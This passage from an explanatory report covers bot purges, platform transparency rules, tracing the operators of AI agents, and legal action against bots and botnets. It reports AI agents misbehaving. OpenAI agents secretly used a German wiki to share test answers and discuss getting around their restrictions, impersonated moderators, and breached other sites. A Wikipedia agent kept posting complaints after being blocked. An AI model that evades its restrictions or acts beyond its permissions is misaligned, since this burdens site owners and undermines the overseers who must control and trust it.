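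X has its own definitions of manipulation and spam, both of which cover activity that a person can do by hand. LBC, a British broadcaster, quotes X's description of manipulation as "bulk, aggressive or disruptive activity" that misleads people or disrupts their experience, and of spam as "unsolicited, repeated actions" that affect other accounts.

| Account | Run by software? | Fake under Meta's definition? | Spam? |
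|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled bot that posts tide tables | Yes | Only if it uses a personal profile | No |
| A cat's profile, written by its owner | No | Yes | No |
| A clerk who pastes one advert under 300 strangers' posts, under his own name | No | No | Yes |
| Burr, posing as a customer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps replying to strangers |

"Inauthentic" usually refers to deception about who is behind one or more accounts. Meta uses "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks that it investigates and removes because of how they behave, regardless of what they post. In a report covering the first half of 2026, it described six such networks, with a total of about 1,450 Facebook accounts and 704 Instagram accounts. That is tiny compared with 1.1 billion, but Meta had to investigate each network. A political campaign run through 1,450 established accounts may also do more harm than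 a million fake accounts that lasted two minutes.

Even figures for what looks like one category can disagree. In December 2025, according to PPC Land, Meta said it had disrupted nearly 12 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres in the first half of that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 10.9 million for the whole of 2025. The company probably counted different things, since the 10.9 million covers centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, while the 12 million covers Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. X's figures also seem inconsistent. LBC reported that X had suspended 800 million accounts in one year, or about 1,500 a minute, yet Bier presented 208 a minute in April as an exceptional effort. Perhaps the annual total includes vast numbers of accounts that X caught just after sign-up, and Bier's figure does not.

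The word "bot" also covers programs that have no account, which causes more confusion. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, people claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian propaganda bots, citing a chart that showed automated traffic from Yandex's network dropping almost to zero. Facciani (2026), in *The Russian Bots Didn’t Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*, explains that the chart mostly showed traffic from web crawlers, which index websites for search engines and don't post on X.

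These totals from Meta, TikTok and X don't separate AI agents from simple scripts or from people. X's figure of 42,000 comes closest, since it refers to chatbots replying without a human in the loop. But that description fits both a script that pastes a model's answer under every post containing a certain word and an agent like Burr that chooses its own actions. A platform would have trouble using its own records to tell the two apart, because the difference lies in software on the operator's computer.

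### What European law makes platforms report

The Digital Services Act, an EU law passed in 2022, is meant to make such figures easier to compare. Platforms must report how many restrictions they imposed on their own initiative, sorted by the rule broken, the method of detection and the type of restriction. They must also report how many complaints users made about these decisions, how long a typical complaint took to resolve and how often the platform reversed its decision. If they use automated tools, they must give indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate.

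The largest platforms report twice a year. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would move its worldwide reports to the same schedule. Its European reports break down account restrictions by reason and by member state, while its worldwide count of fake accounts has no such breakdown.

The Act requires these reports to count "suspensions", but only those for misuse, such as repeatedly posting manifestly illegal content or filing manifestly unfounded complaints. A platform could remove ten million spam bots under its own terms of use and correctly report only a few hundred suspensions. The spam bots belong in the wider count of restrictions, which may also include other measures. Meta, for example, counts actions against groups, pages and advertising accounts as restrictions on the provision of service.

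Automated detection includes both accounts that software suspends without human review and suspicious accounts that it passes to a person. Software makes the decision only in the first case. Meta's 99.9% measures detection, so it does not show how many of the 1.1 billion accounts a person reviewed, although staff cannot have examined most of so many accounts.

Reversal rates are just as ambiguous. If one platform reverses 30% of the suspensions that users appeal and another reverses 5%, the first may make more mistakes, or it may take appeals more seriously. To tell which, an outsider needs to know how many people appealed, who decided the appeals and what an independent check of the unappealed cases found.

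The Act gives people the right to complain about a suspension and forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. Platforms must also generally explain a suspension, except when it involves deceptive high-volume commercial content, which the Act's preamble connects with bots and fake accounts. This exception saves platforms from writing to spammers, but someone whom a detector has mistaken for a spammer may have to contest a decision without knowing the reason. The Act does not require a separate count of AI agents.

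### Wrongful suspensions at Meta

In July 2026 *The New York Times* reported on people who had lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake. One of them, Camille Hanson, ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that she woke one night in March to a notice that Meta had marked her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later an automated process rejected the appeal and notified her that Meta would permanently delete her information and that she could not ask for another review.

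The Hansons run the business from Portugal, so the EU's rules on complaints probably cover them. If no staff member took part in deciding the appeal, the process probably broke those rules.

Athenia Rodney, who had run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child-exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Meta restored her accounts only after the newspaper intervened. Meta also restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright and then restored it a second time.

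Meta did not accuse Hanson or Rodney of being a bot, so neither case was a false positive in bot detection. But someone who loses an account in a bot purge faces the same difficulty if the only appeal is automatic. In March, X users who had lost accounts for "inauthentic behaviors" described vague notices and instant rejections of their appeals, according to PiunikaWeb. Some received emails saying that X had restored their accounts but still could not get into them. One had been waiting more than four months to get back an account with 249,000 followers.

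Meta said in March that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals, and months later it laid off thousands of people, including some who did that work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, replied that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

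The reply may be accurate and still leave the main complaint unanswered. Meta did not say how many mistakes the staff had made, so nobody can work out how many remain. If the 13% is a reduction in mistakes per decision, and the software makes twice as many decisions as the staff did, total mistakes would rise by 74%. Hanson lost her accounts and then her appeal, so the age of the tools also matters little to her.

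Meta publishes a general measure of its mistakes, which it calls "enforcement precision". According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), this was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which implies that roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Six months earlier, Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. That earlier rate is much lower because it divides the mistakes by everything on the platform, most of which Meta never considered removing. With hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, 0.1% would still be hundreds of millions of mistakes.

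Neither number measures how often Meta disables an account by mistake. The 9% error rate on Facebook is implausibly high for its 1.1 billion fake accounts, because so many of them were minutes old and it would mean 99 million wrongful removals in a quarter. But even a 0.1% error rate would mean 1.1 million. For the first time, Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, has agreed to examine how Meta disables accounts.

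### Speed and review

Delay also does harm. If each of X's 42,000 accounts posted 20 replies a day, a three-day review before any suspension would let through about 2.5 million more replies. Spammers also have more reason to reuse a method that works for three days than one that works for twelve hours.

The age of an account is a good guide to how much review it needs. A person wrongly suspended five minutes after signing up loses very little and can try again, but someone with 17 years of posts, or a business with a million followers, may lose an income. Platforms can reasonably let software remove brand-new accounts on strong evidence, and have a person check before closing an old one. Hackers also prefer old accounts, so a sudden change in an old account's behaviour may mean someone has stolen it. In Rodney's case, the right response was to lock out the hackers and return the account to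 her.

A platform can also block new posts from an account within minutes, keep all its data and let staff decide later whether to close it. X's liveness checks, introduced in October, are a step of this kind because a flagged person can respond before losing the account. Permanent deletion is less urgent. Once the account can no longer post, keeping its contents for another six months doesn't harm readers and lets the platform correct a mistake.

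Human review of every appeal would be expensive, and agents could make it more so. A person with 10,000 suspended bots used to have little reason to write 10,000 appeals, but an agent can write a different, plausible one for each account. Software will probably have to sort appeals, but it shouldn't be the same software that made the original decision. If the detector mistook dictated text for a bot's typing, a similar detector will tend to make the same mistake. A reviewer who looks at other evidence, such as years of photographs or a call with the owner, has a better chance of noticing it.

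Platforms decide how certain to be before they act partly on commercial grounds. PPC Land reports that Meta requires 95% certainty before it bans an advertiser, and cites reporting by *The New York Times* that advertisers could collect between 8 and 32 strikes for financial fraud before a ban. VAB argues from this tolerance that Facebook should have banned far more accounts than it did. VAB has an interest in that conclusion because its members, who produce professional video content, compete with Meta for advertisers' budgets. Still, the tolerance contrasts sharply with Hanson's single notice and single appeal. A high threshold reduces mistaken bans of honest advertisers, but it also lets Meta keep earning revenue from dishonest ones.

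### Figures that would let an outsider judge a purge

Platforms most readily announce the number of accounts they removed, but that number alone is among the least informative figures. Meta's page on fake accounts also reports prevalence and the proactive rate. Bier's posts about the July purge also gave the motive and the response time.

| Figure | X's July purge | Meta's fake accounts, Q4 2025 |
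|---|---|---|
| Accounts removed | 42,000 | 1.1 billion |
| Offence | Automated chatbot replies | Being fake, in Meta's broad sense |
| Age and audience of the accounts | Not given | Not given; Meta finds many within minutes |
| Amount remaining afterwards | Not given | About 5% of daily active people |
| Humans removed by mistake | One user's account of a reinstatement | No separate figure |
| Appeals and reversals | Not given | No separate figure |
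| Operators who came back | One example, with 40 changes of method | Not given |

A platform could estimate its mistakes with a modest amount of staff time. Suppose X had picked 1,000 of the 42,000 accounts at random and had staff investigate each for half an hour, which would take one person about three months. If they found ten humans, the best estimate for all 42,000 accounts would be 420 humans, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 770. Counting successful appeals would give a lower number, because some people give up or never see the notice. If 60% of the 420 appealed and reviewers corrected four-fifths of those cases, X would record about 200 reversals, and nearly 220 people would stay locked out.

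Prevalence figures would be more useful if platforms also measured how much content from automated accounts people see. Two hundred active reply bots can spoil more conversations than 20,000 dormant accounts. For a purge like X's, the best test would be to compare the share of replies that came from automated accounts in the week before, the week after and three months later. The last measurement matters most because any purge would look successful for a few days if operators needed a week to rebuild.

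The number of returning operators is probably the hardest figure to obtain. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the removal of about 9,000 "assets" belonging to a terrorist organisation trying to re-establish itself on Meta's services. Meta could count these as a return because it already knew the organisation and had investigated the connections. When a platform suspends an ordinary spam account, it usually learns only that the account broke a rule. If Burr comes back with a new name, inbox and network address, the platform will record a new account and later, perhaps, another successful removal.

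## Finding out who runs an agent

A platform can close Burr's account without knowing that Ines runs it, but it probably needs her help to prevent new ones. If she changes Burr's instruction or turns the program off, the platform won't have to recognise each new account.

Operators can also help repair damage. Volunteers would have to check all sixty encyclopedia articles by Osei's agent, Lintel, because some had invented references. Osei may have logs of the pages the agent opened, and he knows whether it also edited from other accounts. Someone should also answer for the volunteers' lost time, and blocking an account barely affects an operator who took two minutes to open it.

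### Ways to trace an operator

The easiest method is to ask the account. Agents sometimes answer truthfully, but a language model can make up a plausible name, and an operator can instruct it to lie. A platform should therefore ask the named person to confirm the answer before relying on it.

The platform also has whatever the operator supplied at registration, such as an email address, a phone number or a payment card. In Burr's case, the shop's email address leads directly to Ines. Operators who want to hide can use a disposable email address.

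A network address shows which company's connection the account used. If it's a hosting company, it knows which customer rented the machine but won't normally tell a stranger. Some operators use residential proxies, which send traffic through other people's home connections, so the address leads to an unrelated household.

The model provider can often match an agent's output to a paying customer. A platform that doesn't know which provider to ask could send a suspicious post and its exact time to the few companies that supply most agents. Each company would need to have kept the text and be willing to search for it. Neither approach works for an agent that runs on downloaded weights.

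A court can compel a hosting company or model provider to identify its customer. In the United States, a platform can sue an unnamed defendant and ask for a subpoena. That takes lawyers and time, and the company may have deleted its records by then. A hobby site run by one volunteer is unlikely to try it, especially if the company is in another country.

As a last resort, a platform can publish the posts and ask whether anyone recognises them. This takes little effort and may reach the operator, but it can also lead people to harass the wrong person. The platform should save its logs before trying any of these methods, because nearly all of them depend on exact times and addresses.

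### TomWikiAssist

An account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). It wrote articles about Long Bets, a site for public wagers on the distant future, and about two ideas from AI safety research. A volunteer editor, SecretSpectre, became suspicious after several articles and contacted the account. ForkLog reports that the account immediately admitted to being an AI. SecretSpectre told other editors, and one of them, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account as an unapproved bot.

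Gizmodo also reports that editors recognised the agent in early March, so it took them only days. They didn't have to trace its operator because, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent gave the operator's full name without being asked.

This put the editors in an awkward position, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another user's real identity. If a person had posted the name, editors would have known whom to hold responsible. But software posted it, and the name might have been made up, in which case a stranger would have been blamed for the articles. A sensible response to such a message would be to hide the name from public view and contact the person privately.

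The name was correct. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial-modelling company Covexent, confirmed that he ran the agent, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*.

The block stopped the agent's edits to Wikipedia, but the agent kept running and published complaints on a blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a post that lists the articles and adds "I chose them." That is only partly true, because Jacobs had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Jacobs also said he might have suggested that it write about the dispute. Readers of the angry posts could not have known how much of the idea came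 from him, which is another reason it was useful to find him and ask.

One editor had tried to stop the agent with a string of text meant to trigger a refusal from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* describes this as a "kill switch" that editors used to neutralise the agent, but the agent wrote in its posts that the attempt had failed. The agent's account is more believable because it kept posting.

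Finding Jacobs gave editors a person who could change the agent's instructions, but it did not settle the argument. He told Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, that he didn't see what the fuss was about and that Wikipedia's community was burying its head in the sand.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, whose operator they could not identify. It had edited a range of articles through residential proxies and ignored warnings. It disclosed nothing and then became inactive, and an administrator blocked it. The proxies made its network addresses nearly useless for tracing the operator, who could have tried again under another name.

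### Kyle on LinkedIn

The journalist Evan Ratliff never concealed that he was behind Kyle Law, the AI persona that served as chief executive of HurumoAI. Ratliff created the start-up in July 2025 and staffed it with AI agents to investigate how they might fit into workplaces. He documented the experiment on his podcast, *Shell Game*, and stated near the beginning of his Wired article, *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*, that he had created Kyle.

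Ratliff prompted Kyle, an AI agent, to set up and fill in its own LinkedIn profile. The profile combined Kyle's real role at HurumoAI with an invented past, according to extracts in Briefly's *LinkedIn Invited My AI 'Cofounder' to Give a Corporate Talk*. Kyle could already use Slack, send emails and make phone calls, so Ratliff found it easy to let it run the LinkedIn account by itself.

LinkedIn banned Kyle after inviting it to give a corporate talk. The invitation suggests that a bot account can become fairly prominent before LinkedIn enforces its rule against bots.

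LinkedIn did not have to trace Kyle's operator, because the company name on the profile led to a podcast about the experiment. But someone who read only the profile would have found a partly fictional career that did not help identify the operator. The ban closed only one of Kyle's channels. Ratliff still controlled the software and its access to email, phone and Slack.

### DseWiki, from the wiki's side

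DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers. It is about 25 years old and had received only 20 edits in a decade. On 24 May 2026, unfamiliar accounts began posting lists of links there. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison.

The posts increased sharply on 16 June, and the wiki received about 13,000 edits over the next week. The moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June one account warned the others that a deletion sweep seemed to be under way and pointed them to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Some accounts impersonated the site's moderators.

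The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. There is no sign that anyone wrote to the wiki to explain what had happened. The moderator could reasonably have concluded that the deletions had discouraged a spammer.

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found DseWiki while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Reuters reported their findings on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues published their own report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026), the same day. They had found about 18,000 posts by agents, mostly on DseWiki, where Reuters put the number of edits at more than 15,000. The agents, which their developer had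 meant only to read the web, had used the wiki to share answers to timed research questions and to discuss ways around their restrictions.

The researchers connected the posts to OpenAI through several clues. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, and some of these accounts had also posed as moderators, so the names are weak evidence. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The research questions resembled the tests that AI companies give their models.

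The best clue to who ran the agents came from the wiki's logs, where network addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, a day before the posts stopped. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. OpenAI staff might have come to look at someone else's agents that were using the company's name, but that would not explain why the agents stopped the day after the first visit. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably found the activity and shut it down. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, but did not say when it had learned of them.

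Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch, according to Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, published on 9 September. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Leitner didn't blame the software but held "the people and organizations behind it" responsible.

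### How the cases compare

| Question | TomWikiAssist | Kyle | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | A volunteer editor | LinkedIn, though it is unclear how | A moderator noticed the posts; outside researchers recognised them as the work of agents |
| How long did it take? | Days | Unclear | Nine days to notice the posts, and about three months to recognise the agents publicly |
| What led to the operator? | The agent gave his name, and he confirmed it | He had publicised the experiment himself | Account names, server logs and the timing of visits; OpenAI then confirmed it |
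| Who stopped the agent? | An administrator stopped its edits, but it posted elsewhere | LinkedIn closed one account; Ratliff kept control of the software | Probably OpenAI |
| Who found out, and from whom? | Editors from one another, and the public from the press | The public, from Ratliff | The public, from the researchers and Reuters; European officials, from OpenAI |

DseWiki was the only case that required real investigation, and the researchers were lucky with their evidence. The wiki publishes its visitors' network addresses, which most platforms keep private. The agents also used OpenAI's name, and the company's staff visited the wiki from traceable connections. An operator who left none of this evidence would have been much harder to find.

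Satter and Seetharaman reported that six groups of investigators had found traces of agents on more than ten other sites, mainly by matching text, usernames and obscure questions from DseWiki. Von Arx's group counted 23 such sites. Volunteers in a group called Swarmchasers identified likely agent posts on at least 14 sites, including a high-school chemistry wiki. But they could not link most of the newly found sites to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

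Larger platforms can do some of this work themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published its own investigation on 5 October, along with a list of edits. It attributed several incidents to OpenAI's agents, including unapproved attempts to edit pages and an unsuccessful attempt to compromise the foundation's public note-taking tool (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). For some notes, it said only that OpenAI "likely" operated the agents. Although the foundation has its own security staff, it published its findings a month after the DseWiki report, which had described what to look for.

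### OpenAI's case for its silence

OpenAI called the DseWiki activity misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and compared it to examples it had already disclosed. The company also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents, and wrote in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that it was "past time" to define one.

By then OpenAI had published its final report on another incident. In July, a different group of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The report appeared on 26 August and did not explicitly mention the wiki. A spokesperson told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated.

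Critics objected to both the silence and the proposed remedy. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known about the wiki for weeks and that some investigators who wanted to look more widely had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, said that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and asked lawmakers to extend reporting requirements to every company (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

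OpenAI was right that companies had not agreed on when to publish such reports. A model that misbehaves in a test and harms nobody may not deserve a public announcement each time. But OpenAI already had rules for some incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. And a company whose agents have filled a website with thousands of pages can write to the site's owner without an industry standard.

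### Article 55 and the gap in American law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to track serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

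An EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a deadline of 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Nolan attributes these deadlines to Article 55, but that article doesn't specify any number of days. The deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into either category.

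The Act's definition of a serious incident has the same difficulty. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A volunteer's lost hours would be hard to fit into that list. OpenAI also seems to have been running the agents internally, which may matter because the Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the market.

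On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). The Commission would not say when it received the report. If it was in June or July, European officials knew about the agents long before the wiki's host had a public explanation. If it was in September, OpenAI reported the incident only around the time outsiders made it public. Either way, the report doesn't prove that Article 55 applied, since a company may report an unclear case to be safe.

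Other incidents have left it just as unclear what companies must report under the EU AI Act. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face breach and a separate incident involving an Anthropic model, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these cases.

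Article 55 also places no duty on ordinary operators such as Ines or Jacobs, who use a model but do not provide it. It requires the provider to report to officials, but not to tell the owner of an affected site. Even if OpenAI had reported within a day, DseWiki's moderator might have gone on deleting pages without knowing whose they were.

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to Nolan, and Johnston said the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered it. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while it was answering the EU. A company risks much less by ignoring a lawmaker's letter than by ignoring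 a legal duty.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September, together with six reports of other misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes these as observations from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. Some of the reports involved outside services, including public hosting sites where models had uploaded files without asking the user.

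Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI says it will publish a report within six business days if the case is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and Fried and Sabin give no fixed deadline for them. OpenAI may publish an initial notice first, but it can delay details for security or legal reasons. If reviewers decide against disclosure, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leadership.

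If OpenAI had applied the 12-day limit, counting from the first linked visit to DseWiki on 21 June, it would have published a report by about 8 July. Instead, the public learned of the incident from other people on 4 September, 75 days after that visit. But the framework generally assigns complex cases involving third parties to the slowest track, so an incident on somebody else's website could still take months to become public.

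The framework is voluntary, and its six- and 12-day limits apply to publication, not to contacting the affected site. A separate, shorter deadline for contacting site owners would be easier to meet. In June, before it finished investigating, OpenAI could have sent the moderator a two-line email saying that the agents belonged to it and that it had stopped them. The moderator would then have known whom to ask for help with the cleanup.

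## Orders from courts and governments

Courts and government agencies can compel a hosting company to name its customer. They can also seize property an operator relies on, order named people to stop, impose penalties, or order a company to cut off a service. Each step needs a legal basis, and few of the relevant laws were written with bots in mind. Prosecutors and companies have mostly relied on laws about sanctions, hacking and exports.

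### The Russian bot farm on X

On 9 July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains behind a network of accounts on X that posed as Americans. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* reports that Russian operatives had used the domains to register 968 accounts. A senior editor at RT, the Russian state news network, oversaw the development of the AI software that generated the accounts.

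The domains, MLRTR.com and Otanmail.com, let the operatives create as many email addresses as they liked and use each one to register another account. Once the government controlled the domains, the operatives could no longer receive confirmation messages or reset passwords through them. But accounts that were already logged in could probably have continued to post.

X voluntarily suspended those accounts for breaking its terms, and the Justice Department only searched them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Justice Department seizes domains linked to Russian disinformation campaign* (2024). CyberScoop, however, described the government as having seized them. A search warrant compels a platform to hand over records about an account, such as the network addresses used to log in, but it doesn't give the government control of the account or require the platform to close it.

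The legal basis for the seizure would not work against most bot operators. The Justice Department argued that registering American domains for the FSB, Russia's security service, broke US sanctions law, and that paying for them broke money-laundering law. Neither argument would apply to Ines, who pays for her own server.

*DOJ Disrupts Suspected Russian Bot Farm* (Morgan, 2024) dates the FBI's affidavit to 27 June, 12 days before the announcement, though the investigation must have started earlier. The DOJ's operation did not disable the software or stop the people who ran it. They could have bought another domain for about $10 and started again.

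The 968 accounts are far fewer than the 42,000 that X removed in one sweep in July 2026. But X published no evidence about who ran the 42,000, while the FBI set out its case against the Russian network in a public court document.

### Penalties for ticket-buying software

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, to target ticket-buying bots, but the law prohibits using any means to get around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek civil penalties without proving that the buyer deceived anyone about being human. This partly explains why there have been cases under the BOTS Act but none reported under California's SB 1001. Ticket brokers are also easier to find than most bot operators, because they have to pay for the tickets and resell them.

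The first case did not come until 2021, when the FTC accused three New York brokers of using automated software to buy tens of thousands of tickets, which they resold for millions of dollars more than they had paid. The settlement imposed more than $31 million in penalties, according to the FTC's announcement, republished by ICPEN, an international network of consumer-protection agencies. The brokers couldn't afford that, so they had to pay only $3.7 million, or about 12%.

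The gap between the penalty and the required payment is wider in the latest case. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed in Georgia on 27 July, accuses Elite Events and Tickets, which also traded as Smart Scalpers, and two of its managers of breaking the Act. MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics* reports that the proposed settlement includes more than $10.7 million in penalties but suspends most of that after a payment of $300,000, less than 3% of the total. The full amount becomes due if the defendants have misrepresented their finances.

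The FTC filed that settlement on the same day as the complaint, so it did not have to wait for a trial. A contested case takes much longer. The FTC sued Key Investment Group, another ticket reseller, on 18 August 2025, and *FTC v KIG* (2026) shows that in January 2026 the two sides were still filing arguments about whether to dismiss the case.

The FTC objects to Key Investment Group's use of false email addresses, extra SIM cards and browsers that hide network addresses, among other things, according to Relix's *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations*. The company replied that ticket sellers' limits apply to each person, not to a whole company, and that the FTC's reading would put nearly every large company in violation.

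The same dispute could arise over an agent with many accounts. If forty of a company's employees each ask an agent to buy two tickets, the company can argue that each stayed within their limit. That argument is much harder to make if one operator's agent invented the forty buyers.

In the 2021 and 2026 settlements, the FTC announced about $42 million in penalties but required payment of about $4 million. The amount collected understates the effect of these cases, which can bankrupt a small broker or deter others. But a penalty doesn't disable ticket-buying software, so other brokers can keep using it.

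### Disabling malware on other people's routers

In January 2024, the FBI disabled a malicious program called Moobot on hundreds of home and small-office routers, without the consent of the people who had installed it. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was using the routers as a botnet, a network of infected devices that someone controls remotely. The "bots" in a botnet are the devices themselves, not accounts on a platform.

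According to the Justice Department, the FBI sent commands through the Moobot malware to copy and then delete stolen and malicious files on the infected routers. It also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management, which stopped the GRU from logging back in. The routers temporarily recorded routing information, but not message content, so that investigators could see whether the GRU was trying to interfere with the operation.

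A judge can normally issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district, but a botnet may have devices in dozens of districts. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure provides an exception, which its drafters wrote with botnets in mind, according to a Justice Department warrant filing. It lets one judge authorise remote searches in other districts if the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers, someone has damaged the computers without authorisation, and they are in at least five districts. The FBI relied on this rule in its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* to reach routers infected by another group of state-sponsored hackers.

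The rule covers searching, seizing and copying electronic information. It doesn't expressly authorise the FBI to repair someone else's router, so officials have to justify deletions and changed settings as part of a seizure. The rule also requires officials to make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, but they can do this after the search.

The owners of these routers had done nothing wrong, except that some had left a default password in place. An error in the FBI's commands could have cut off a clinic's internet connection. Even the intended change, blocking remote management, would lock out a technician who looks after an office's router from home. The FBI reduced this risk by making the firewall changes reversible. Leaving the malware in place would also have harmed owners, because the GRU could have kept spying through their routers.

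A court-authorised cleanup may not last. The Justice Department disrupted a botnet called VPNFilter in 2018, and its apparent successor was in use as early as June 2019. When the government acted against the successor in 2022, owners still had to remove infections and install security updates themselves. The Justice Department says that in a 2026 operation against the GRU, the FBI again sent commands to compromised American routers, this time to reset the settings that direct a device to websites.

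Investigators can disrupt a botnet without entering people's devices by seizing the servers that send the devices commands. In March 2026, American authorities did this to four botnets that had infected more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). Canadian and German authorities acted against the operators at the same time, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. This method poses less risk to owners, but it doesn't remove the malware from their devices.

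Neither kind of botnet operation would be easy to use against Burr. Ines rented the server and installed the program herself, so nobody damaged the machine without authorisation, and only one machine is involved. An agent that broke into strangers' computers and started copies of itself there would come much closer to meeting the conditions in Rule 41.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts have found cases harder to decide when a user wants the agent on the platform. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request, that would have let Amazon identify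 and block the Assistant.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A civil claim also requires that the access yielded information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

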